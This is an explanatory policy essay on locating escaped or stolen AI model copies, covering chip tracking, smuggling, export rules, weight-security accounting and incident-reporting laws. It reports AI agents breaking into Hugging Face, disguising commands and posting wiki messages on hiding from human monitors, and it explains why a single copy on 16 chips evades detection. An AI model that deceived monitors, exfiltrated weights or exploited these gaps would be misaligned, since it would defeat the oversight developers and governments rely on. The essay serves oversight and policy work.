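The technique seems to work. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that its developers have demonstrated it on the H100, a widely used data-centre chip from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. But the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Nvidia staff told Representative Bill Foster, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster cosponsors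 the bill and the staff put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later actions fit his account.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets a customer verify the identity and location of its chips for US government audits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it does this using communication delays and data that the servers report about themselves.

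The Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. The world had the equivalent of at least 15 million H100s in January. Even if each covered chip were as powerful as three H100s, the software would cover only about 2% of that total.

The Chip Security Act may soon widen the coverage. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish article drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports that the negotiated text of the annual US defence bill, released on December 8, includes the Act. The bill still needed final votes in both chambers at that point. At least in the committee's version, the Act would apply only to chips that go to or move within foreign countries, so it would not cover a copy running on a server in Ohio.

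### How many chips have gone missing

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. But *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. He described the supply chain as vast and complicated, with leaks.

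Smugglers usually declare a permitted destination, often in Southeast Asia, and then ship the chips on to China, as ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has an interest in the problem, but prosecutors describe much the same method. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At an illustrative $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 62,000 chips in one case.

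Estimates of the total are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because researchers rely on court cases, online advertisements and reports by people in the trade, and successful smuggling rarely shows up in these sources. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office, describes a bill, passed by the Senate in May, that would pay informants for reporting illegal exports. The bill might narrow the range a little.

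Businesses or governments almost certainly hold the smuggled chips and use them deliberately, but the chips show how much hardware is already unaccounted for. Even the lowest estimate, 10,000 chips, would be enough to run 625 copies of the trillion-parameter model. If an escaped copy were running on one of those machines, a location check by the chip's maker would not work unless the new owner allowed the chip to respond.

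### Checking who rents them

A system without its own chips has to rent or steal time on someone else's. For many years, US export rules did not cover renting. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, had held since 2009 that selling computing time over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore lawfully use one in Malaysia.

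A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of that gap. BIS (2026) describes it as aligning remote access with the existing limits on shipping chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

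The rule measures a "large amount" in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. The threshold is 12 million. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it counts for 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting one job between two buildings that work as a single system.

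This was not designed to find uncontrolled systems and will do little to find them. One customer could run 47 copies of the trillion-parameter model on 16 chips each and stay below the threshold. The check is also based on where a company has its headquarters, but an agent on a stolen account would appear under the name of an ordinary customer, perhaps an American one. A rule for finding uncontrolled systems would have to require a check that a real person is responsible for each account, including accounts that rent only a few chips.

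The same rule removed the export category for AI model weights. The government had created that category in a January 2025 rule and announced four months later that it would not enforce that rule, so the removal changes little in practice. US export law now has a fairly detailed system for tracking chips but no separate category for model weights.

### Seeing a data centre from outside

Chip records can't help investigators find chips that were never recorded, but investigators can also look for large undeclared sites from outside, because such sites use a great deal of electricity and give all of it off as heat. Satellite images show the buildings, rooftop cooling equipment and nearby substations. Building permits and grid connection records provide further evidence where the authorities publish them.

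Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has produced some of the most detailed public estimates of this kind. In a November 2026 report, it estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

Electricity use is an imprecise guide to computing capacity because newer chips do more work with the same power. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* translates into the equivalent of 103,000 and 1.7 million H100s. That is about 515 H100-equivalents per megawatt in 2023 and 895 in 2025. An analyst who knows only that a hidden site draws 100 megawatts could therefore estimate its capacity at anywhere from about 51,000 to 89,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch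 AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives its results as 90% intervals to allow for uncertain inputs like the amount of computing per megawatt.

From outside, investigators can identify a factory-sized building that uses as much power as a town for no stated reason. They can't tell with any certainty whether it is an AI site or a cryptocurrency mine, or whether a model running there is stolen or lawful, so somebody has to go there and ask.

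### Checking what chips are running

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was an AI model) proposes one of the best-known ways for an inspector to check what a chip has been used for. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run had produced each snapshot. A snapshot that matched no declared run would suggest that the chip had been used for undeclared work.

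Shavit wanted to detect large training runs that broke an agreement between countries, and random sampling suits that purpose. If an undeclared run uses 10% of the chips at a site, inspectors who check 29 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Random sampling is impractical for finding a single running copy of a trained model, because the copy needs so few chips. If it ran on 16 of the world's 15 million chips, inspectors would have to check about 2.6 million, or 17%, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 16.

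The scheme also requires that the owner be unable to tamper with the chip's software or keep the chip off the list. The scheme is still a research proposal. The mechanisms named in the draft Chip Security Act deal with where a chip is and who controls it, so even full use of them would not reveal what the chip is running.

### One copy against the world's stock

How much these measures could find depends on the size of what is hidden. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total AI computing capacity at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to January 8, 2026. It is the latest total Epoch AI has published in this form, but it is well out of date. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work, reports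 that capacity has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Eleven months of growth at those rates would bring the total to about 45 million H100 equivalents by early December, with a range of 37 to 55 million.

The table compares some hidden uses with the January figure. The number of chips per copy comes from the earlier replication examples, and the power per chip (about 1.1 kilowatts, including cooling and everything else) comes from OpenAI's 2025 figures. The training site is an illustration.

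| Hidden use | H100s needed | Power | Share of the January stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, 1 trillion parameters | 16 | 18 kilowatts | 1 in 940,000 |
| One copy, 5 trillion parameters | 64 | 72 kilowatts | 1 in 230,000 |
| 1,000 copies, 1 trillion parameters | 16,000 | 18 megawatts | 0.1% |
| A large training site | 100,000 | 112 megawatts | 0.7% |
| 10,000 copies, 1 trillion parameters | 160,000 | 179 megawatts | 1.1% |

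The training site would be hard to hide from a determined search. Its owner would have to get 100,000 chips from a handful of designers, arrange a power supply large enough for tens of thousands of homes, and remove the heat. An owner who hid the chip purchases would still have to explain the electricity use and the building. These clues come from different records, so a mistake or a lie in one would not invalidate the others.

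Ten thousand copies in one place would be just as conspicuous. If they were spread over 10,000 rented servers, no single site would stand out. But at the earlier illustrative rate of $23,000 a month for each copy, they would cost $230 million a month, which someone would have to pay or overlook. Unpaid bills and customer complaints would probably reveal that many copies before anyone noticed them in world totals.

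A single copy uses as much power as about 14 American homes and would fit in at most two server cabinets in an ordinary commercial building. The figure of 15 million chips is a rounded estimate, and an error of only half a million would be enough chips for 31,000 copies. The uncertainty about growth since January is some 18 million chips, enough for more than a million copies. No realistic improvement in the world totals would reduce the error to the 16 chips that one copy needs.

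Better records of individual chips wouldn't solve this either. If the copy runs on a rented server, the chips belong to a cloud company, are where they should be, and use a normal amount of power for a busy machine. If someone bought the server legally, the registry lists it under its owner's name. Only a check of the workload would expose the copy. Smaller models are even harder to find because some run on one chip, and that chip may be of a kind that sales figures leave out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only dedicated AI chips from five large designers, but people have already run models on gaming cards and TV boxes.

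Accounting for chips can therefore limit how large an uncontrolled system could grow without anyone noticing, but it can't rule out a small one. The limit is still useful because a copy would need many more chips to train a better successor or start a large workforce. That would move it from the upper rows of the table, where these measures are useless, to the lower rows, where they work.

### Accounting inside a developer

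A developer tracking copies of its own models has much less to watch than someone monitoring the world's data centres. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the standard work on protecting weights, describes about 38 ways to get at them and five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. Its main recommendations include gathering all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely watched systems, reducing the number of people who can reach them, and making it harder to extract the weights through the services that use them.

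Each copy of a model has to be guarded separately, so it helps to keep fewer of them. A developer with 40 checkpoints, each stored in five places, has 200 files to guard. Keeping two copies of each would reduce that to 80. For every file, the inventory should record a fingerprint calculated from its contents, the checkpoint it came from, its location, the key that opens it and, eventually, its deletion. Staff then have to compare the inventory with what is on the disks, as a nuclear plant does when it stops to measure its material. OpenAI was late to discover that a checkpoint was still in service, which suggests that it had relied too much on its inventory.

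Records of transfers might reveal a stolen copy that the inventory can't. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* has an entry for the "shipper/receiver difference", the gap between what one plant recorded sending and what the next recorded receiving. A developer can make the same comparison between its own machines. Suppose its storage system recorded sending 500 terabytes of weights to inference servers in a month, and the servers recorded receiving 498. The missing two terabytes could hold two copies of a one-terabyte model. Computers count bytes exactly, so the difference should be zero. Broken transfers and lost log entries will often explain a discrepancy, but staff can investigate each one.

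An intruder who stole weights from an inference server would not disturb that balance, because the weights had arrived there properly. To catch this kind of theft, the developer has to measure how much data leaves each server. A company-wide total is nearly useless for a popular model, but per-server totals work much better. A hypothetical service might write 100 billion tokens a day at four bytes each, or 400 gigabytes, from 500 servers. Together the servers would send out a terabyte every two and a half days, but each one would send only 0.8 gigabytes a day and need more than three years to send a terabyte. A cap at twice the normal amount would hardly affect customers, and a thief using one machine would still need well over a year to send that much.

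Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it limited the rate at which data could leave the systems holding its weights and began requiring two people to authorise access to them. Its more recent default block on outbound traffic, described earlier, is stricter.

A thief can't run a copy of an encrypted model file without the key, so the developer can also count key releases. If a separate system hands out the keys and records each release, staff can compare the total with the number of approved model launches. RAND also recommended confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. This would have been valuable against agents with administrator rights, like those inside OpenAI in July, if they had reached such a machine. But whoever controls the server can still use the model there, and attackers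 have broken such protected areas before.

### Objections to keeping accounts

The industry's complaint about cost is mostly about lost sales, since foreign customers might prefer chips that don't report on them. Some companies disagree and have written to support the Chip Security Act. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would allow more exports, because the government could then approve sales it would otherwise refuse for fear of smuggling. Direct costs needn't be high, because software for timing replies can run on existing chips and auditors can check samples. By the rule of three, if auditors look for 300 randomly chosen chips at a site and find them all, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% are missing, whether the site holds 10,000 chips or a million.

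The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that building location checks into chips could give attackers a new way in. This risk should be taken more seriously than it usually is, because some of those chips hold the model weights that the accounts are supposed to protect. A location check needs only a short signed message, so an operator could allow that message and block everything else. Software that collects detailed data about a server is harder to confine, and developers would be right to keep it off their most sensitive machines.

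The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers privacy concerns by saying that ping-based checks do not enable government surveillance. That is largely fair for location checks, since they reveal a chip's distance from the trusted server but nothing about the owner's data. The argument doesn't cover checks on customers or workloads. To limit the intrusion, chips in Shavit's design would record short fingerprints of the weights rather than full copies, but the developer would still have to open its training records to an inspector when asked.

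Evasion through older chips is a bigger problem for finding escaped copies than for finding anyone trying to compete with the largest developers. Chips already sold have no built-in location mechanism, and their owners may refuse to install one. If the world's stock keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 will make up only about 9% of the total two years later, so such a competitor will need new chips, which the registry would cover. But an escaped copy of the trillion-parameter model needs only 16 chips, so the older chips would still be enough for more than 900,000 copies, or fewer if some had broken down.

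The worry about power is the hardest to answer. Whoever holds a complete record of the world's AI chips and what they run would know a great deal about every company, university and government that uses AI, and could use that knowledge to favour a domestic firm or pressure a critic. Nvidia sells most of these chips and also operates the tracking software, and the record would serve the US government first. Defenders of such schemes usually propose dividing the records among several bodies, giving inspectors yes-or-no answers instead of raw data, and exempting small users.

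The exemption is the main protection for ordinary people, but it also removes any chance of finding a single copy. A threshold of 758 H100s exempts nearly all small businesses and researchers, and also anything running on 16 chips. If the threshold were lowered to 16, the authorities would need to know what a huge number of lawful users were running. Scrutinising chip users seems reasonable when the target is a hidden training site, because few organisations are large enough to come under suspicion and there is a good chance of finding the site. It seems hard to justify for one loose copy, at least while the evidence for such a copy is as thin as it is now. Developers can reduce that risk much more cheaply by guarding the weights before anyone takes them.

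## Who must report an escape, and who could order a search

Authorities can't look for an escaped system that nobody has told them about, and the developer is often the first to know. California, New York and the European Union each have a law, written before July 2026, that requires large AI developers to report some incidents to a government office. The two American laws mainly cover deaths, injuries and enormous damage. Few of the escapes found so far would clearly have to be reported.

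### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the developer must report any "critical safety incident". This includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or bodily injury. It also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The only incident that counts without any harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

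The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies these definitions but covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Under either law, a developer that found a stolen copy of its model running in a foreign data centre might not have to tell anyone, because theft of weights becomes reportable only once somebody is hurt. This is a serious gap, since the best time to search for an uncontrolled copy is before it hurts anybody.

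The EU's rules are better on this point. Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The exact deadlines are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply. OpenAI has signed it. A summary by the law firm BCLP, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives the deadlines as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code counts the exfiltration of weights as such a breach, including by the model itself, whether or not anyone is hurt.

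Developers don't need to be certain before they report. For infrastructure incidents, reasonable suspicion of the model is enough, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

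| Law | First report due | Recipient | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Covered |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Covered |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Probably not covered before release |

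If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could give officials an early warning, but they needn't list every incident.

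The EU's rules are weak on unreleased models. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Developers run these models in training and tests, where most of the known escapes began.

### The Hugging Face attack under these laws

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and no published account suggests damage close to $1 billion, so only the deception clause could have made it reportable in California. There is a fair case that it did, because some agents disguised their commands, and the test they were taking was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But OpenAI could argue that none of this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project,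 told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events". He is probably right about most of the events, though the deception clause makes the July attack less clear-cut. New York's law would raise the same question, but with a much shorter reporting deadline.

In the EU, the attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI learned of its role on July 20, so under the code a report would have been due by July 25. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that an internal research model carried out most of the attack, and that Article 55 may not apply to a model that was never on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, ran about 5% of the agents. That should be enough to bring the attack under the Act, unless using the model in an internal test counts as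 research. It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a report.

### Why OpenAI kept the wiki postings quiet

The wiki postings fit these laws even less well. OpenAI disputes that they involved hacking, and they injured nobody. Some messages explained how to hide from human monitors, which comes close to California's deception clause, but it would be hard to show that a message board full of shared test answers made a catastrophe more likely. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says the code of practice has a similar gap, because a dormant wiki filled with agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of its categories.

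OpenAI classed the two cases differently. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said that it followed a normal security response for Hugging Face and disclosed its role the next day. It classed the wiki postings as misalignment, meaning that a model had acted against its developer's intentions. The company had usually treated misalignment as a research topic and written about it in technical publications. It considered the wiki case similar to examples it had already shared, so it did not announce it separately. This is a poor excuse, because a general account of misbehaving agents did not help the wiki's moderator, who was deleting the agents' pages without knowing whose they were.

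OpenAI said nothing publicly until Reuters reported the case. Nolan writes that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the postings for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. When it confirmed the case, it promised a framework for disclosing misalignment within weeks.

OpenAI also said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such cases, which is only partly true. OpenAI had signed the EU code, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* already included a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. But it had no rule for reporting misbehaviour that fell short of a security breach or measurable harm.

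On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. People on OpenAI's network had visited the wiki on June 21 and 22. If OpenAI became aware of the problem then, and if the code's 15-day limit applied, the report was due by about July 7. If OpenAI sent it only after the Reuters story, officials learned nothing through the law that they couldn't have read in the news. A machine-written OECD summary says the EU is investigating, but the Commission confirmed only that it had received the report.

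Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Casar asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

### What OpenAI's framework requires

OpenAI published the framework on September 16 as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then review it. OpenAI will publish a report within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, and Fried and Sabin mention no fixed limit for them. An employee who thinks the reviewers were wrong to keep a case private can appeal to senior leaders.

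The framework generally puts complex cases that involve third parties on its slowest track, so it is weakest for the escapes that matter most to outsiders. OpenAI can issue an early notice in such a case but doesn't have to. It can also delay details for security or legal reasons, or to give an affected company time to fix a flaw. These reasons are sensible, but OpenAI decides when they apply.

OpenAI wrote that it had observed the behaviour within the previous six months, or since about mid-March. Fried and Sabin report that the earliest of the six incidents happened in October. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice that incident. Disclosure deadlines don't help during that time, because the process starts only when somebody flags a case.

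### Who could compel a search

A report contains only what the developer has found. To learn what the developer missed, an authority would have to demand its records, inspect its machines or order it to search again.

No US agency appears to have a general power to order a search for uncontrolled AI systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI, so officials must rely on state laws and statutes written for other purposes. The reporting provisions in California and New York let officials review a report and pass it to other agencies, but do not provide for inspecting a data centre. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report an incident, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Bad publicity would probably hurt a company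 of OpenAI's size more than these penalties.

State attorneys general have gone furthest in practice. After the July attack, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent the company a subpoena. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating too. A company has to look for the records a subpoena describes, so a carefully written subpoena could have nearly the same effect as an order to search.

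Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, so a criminal investigation could also lead to a search. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, examines the main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone acted knowingly or intentionally, which is difficult if an agent did something its operator neither wanted nor expected. Evidence that the operator had ignored warnings or switched off safeguards could make intent or knowledge easier to prove. OpenAI had warnings in May and June, and ran the test with reduced safeguards. Investigators need much less evidence to get a search warrant than prosecutors need for a conviction.

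The federal government can act against a model when it finds a law that applies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. But cutting off customers would not stop a model running inside the company, let alone a copy outside it.

The EU has the clearest powers over AI developers. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a provider, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. As with the reporting duty, it is doubtful whether these powers apply to a model the provider has never released.

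Britain does not appear to have a comparable law for AI developers. AISI tests models by agreement with the companies that make them and can't compel them to give access. The police could seek a warrant if they suspected a computer crime, and the data-protection regulator can demand information where personal data is involved. Both powers depend on somebody suspecting an offence or a data breach, which is unlikely if nobody has noticed the escape.

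### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would fill much of the American gap. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) announced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. It would require them to be able to shut down those systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

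Several of the bill's triggers require no injury. They include a system hiding its actions from a monitor, interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, or getting unauthorised access to its own weights. If the department found such an incident had occurred, it could order the developer to slow down, suspend or shut down the system. The developer would have to preserve the weights and activity records so that evidence was not destroyed during a clean-up. Officials would check compliance by audit, on-site inspection or other forensic review. They could also issue subpoenas, and a company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

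But the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the drafters can't have written the exclusion with that case in mind. The exclusion may still exempt the attack, because the agents were taking a test. A government lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had left it. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a developer would surely rely on that phrase. Congress could close the gap by exempting only what happens inside the test environment.

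The bill might apply more clearly to the wiki postings than to the attack its sponsors cited, at least if the exercises were part of training and not tests. Agents on the wiki were trying to hide from monitors, and the bill doesn't exempt training.

A shutdown order also wouldn't reach a stolen copy running elsewhere, but officials could demand developer records that might help them trace it.

In *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, August 6, 2026), Lieu said that the continuing hacks made the bill more urgent. The bill does not appear to have advanced since. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

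### Outsiders with standing access

Developers have given some outsiders access by agreement. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff members would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

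In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each works within an agreed scope, which could matter a good deal, as it did in METR and Redwood's earlier investigation.

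The White House is asking for something closer to a financial audit. In a September 29 accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start before those standards exist. The commitments are voluntary, and it is not yet clear what the auditors will be able to see or whether they will publish anything.

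Of these arrangements, METR's at Anthropic seems the most likely to find an escape that the developer missed, since people with an employee's access can follow a lead without asking for each file. But METR lacks the legal authority that bank examiners have. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan before these agreements that evaluators' access to OpenAI was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that evaluators would want to stay on good terms with the company. He wanted dozens of fully independent investigators with as much time and access as they needed. The newer agreements give evaluators better access, but they still depend on the companies for it.

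### Escapes that cross borders

An agent can act in several countries, but an authority's powers mostly stop at its own border. Agents run by OpenAI, an American company, posted on a German wiki and took data from an Australian government system. The Kill Switch Act would let US officials investigate abroad only where "applicable law" allows it, so they would usually need the other country's government to help.

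That help would be hardest to get if a copy were running in China, or if a Chinese model were running in the United States. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November, and Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. Neither government is publicly known to have used the channel.

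Such a channel could at least let one government warn the other that an attack came from an escaped system and was not deliberate. Asking for help with a search would be harder, because the requesting government would have to share addresses, keys and perhaps ways to recognise the model, and the other might be tempted to keep any weights it found.

### Whether reporting should be mandatory

The wiki case is the best argument for mandatory reporting. OpenAI knew about it, but nobody outside the company had a clear right to be told, and the public found out only because four people went looking. If all developers reported to one office, it could also spot connections that no single developer can see. The same mistake by Irregular gave both Anthropic's and Meta's models internet access, and after the first report such an office could have asked who else used those test environments. Voluntary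 disclosure also makes open companies look worse, since those that publish most appear to have the most incidents.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to go further and require companies to publish what their engineers asked of an agent and what it did. This would let outsiders check a developer's account of what happened. The records could also reveal working attack methods and other people's stolen keys, so a public version would need heavy editing.

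Existing laws deal with that risk by keeping reports confidential. California and New York exempt them from public-records requests, and the Kill Switch Act would do the same. The public gets anonymised annual summaries instead. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the due date for the first summary, and New York's will follow a year later. Confidentiality protects security details but does little to help the owner of a small website who needs to know that agents have been there. A duty to notify victims directly would help more.

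Reports of minor incidents could also overwhelm the office that receives them. If a law had required a report on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's large scan flagged, officials would have had almost no chance of picking out the four known break-ins. A better rule would require a prompt report on each break-in, each case of missing model weights and each system that resists shutdown, plus quarterly counts of everything else.

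The most difficult objection to mandatory reporting is that it gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or becomes aware of it, so a company that never reads its old transcripts has nothing to report. Anything it does find could become evidence in a lawsuit. The European Commission has tried to ease this fear by saying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether that will hold in practice. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine. American courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so choosing not to look carries legal risk too.

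None of this obliges a developer to search. The EU comes closest, because Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents and the code expects them to watch news reports and incident databases. But a company could do all of that without searching its own records. Developers would gain much less by not looking if a law required them to search their records on a fixed schedule and report what they had searched, even when they found nothing.
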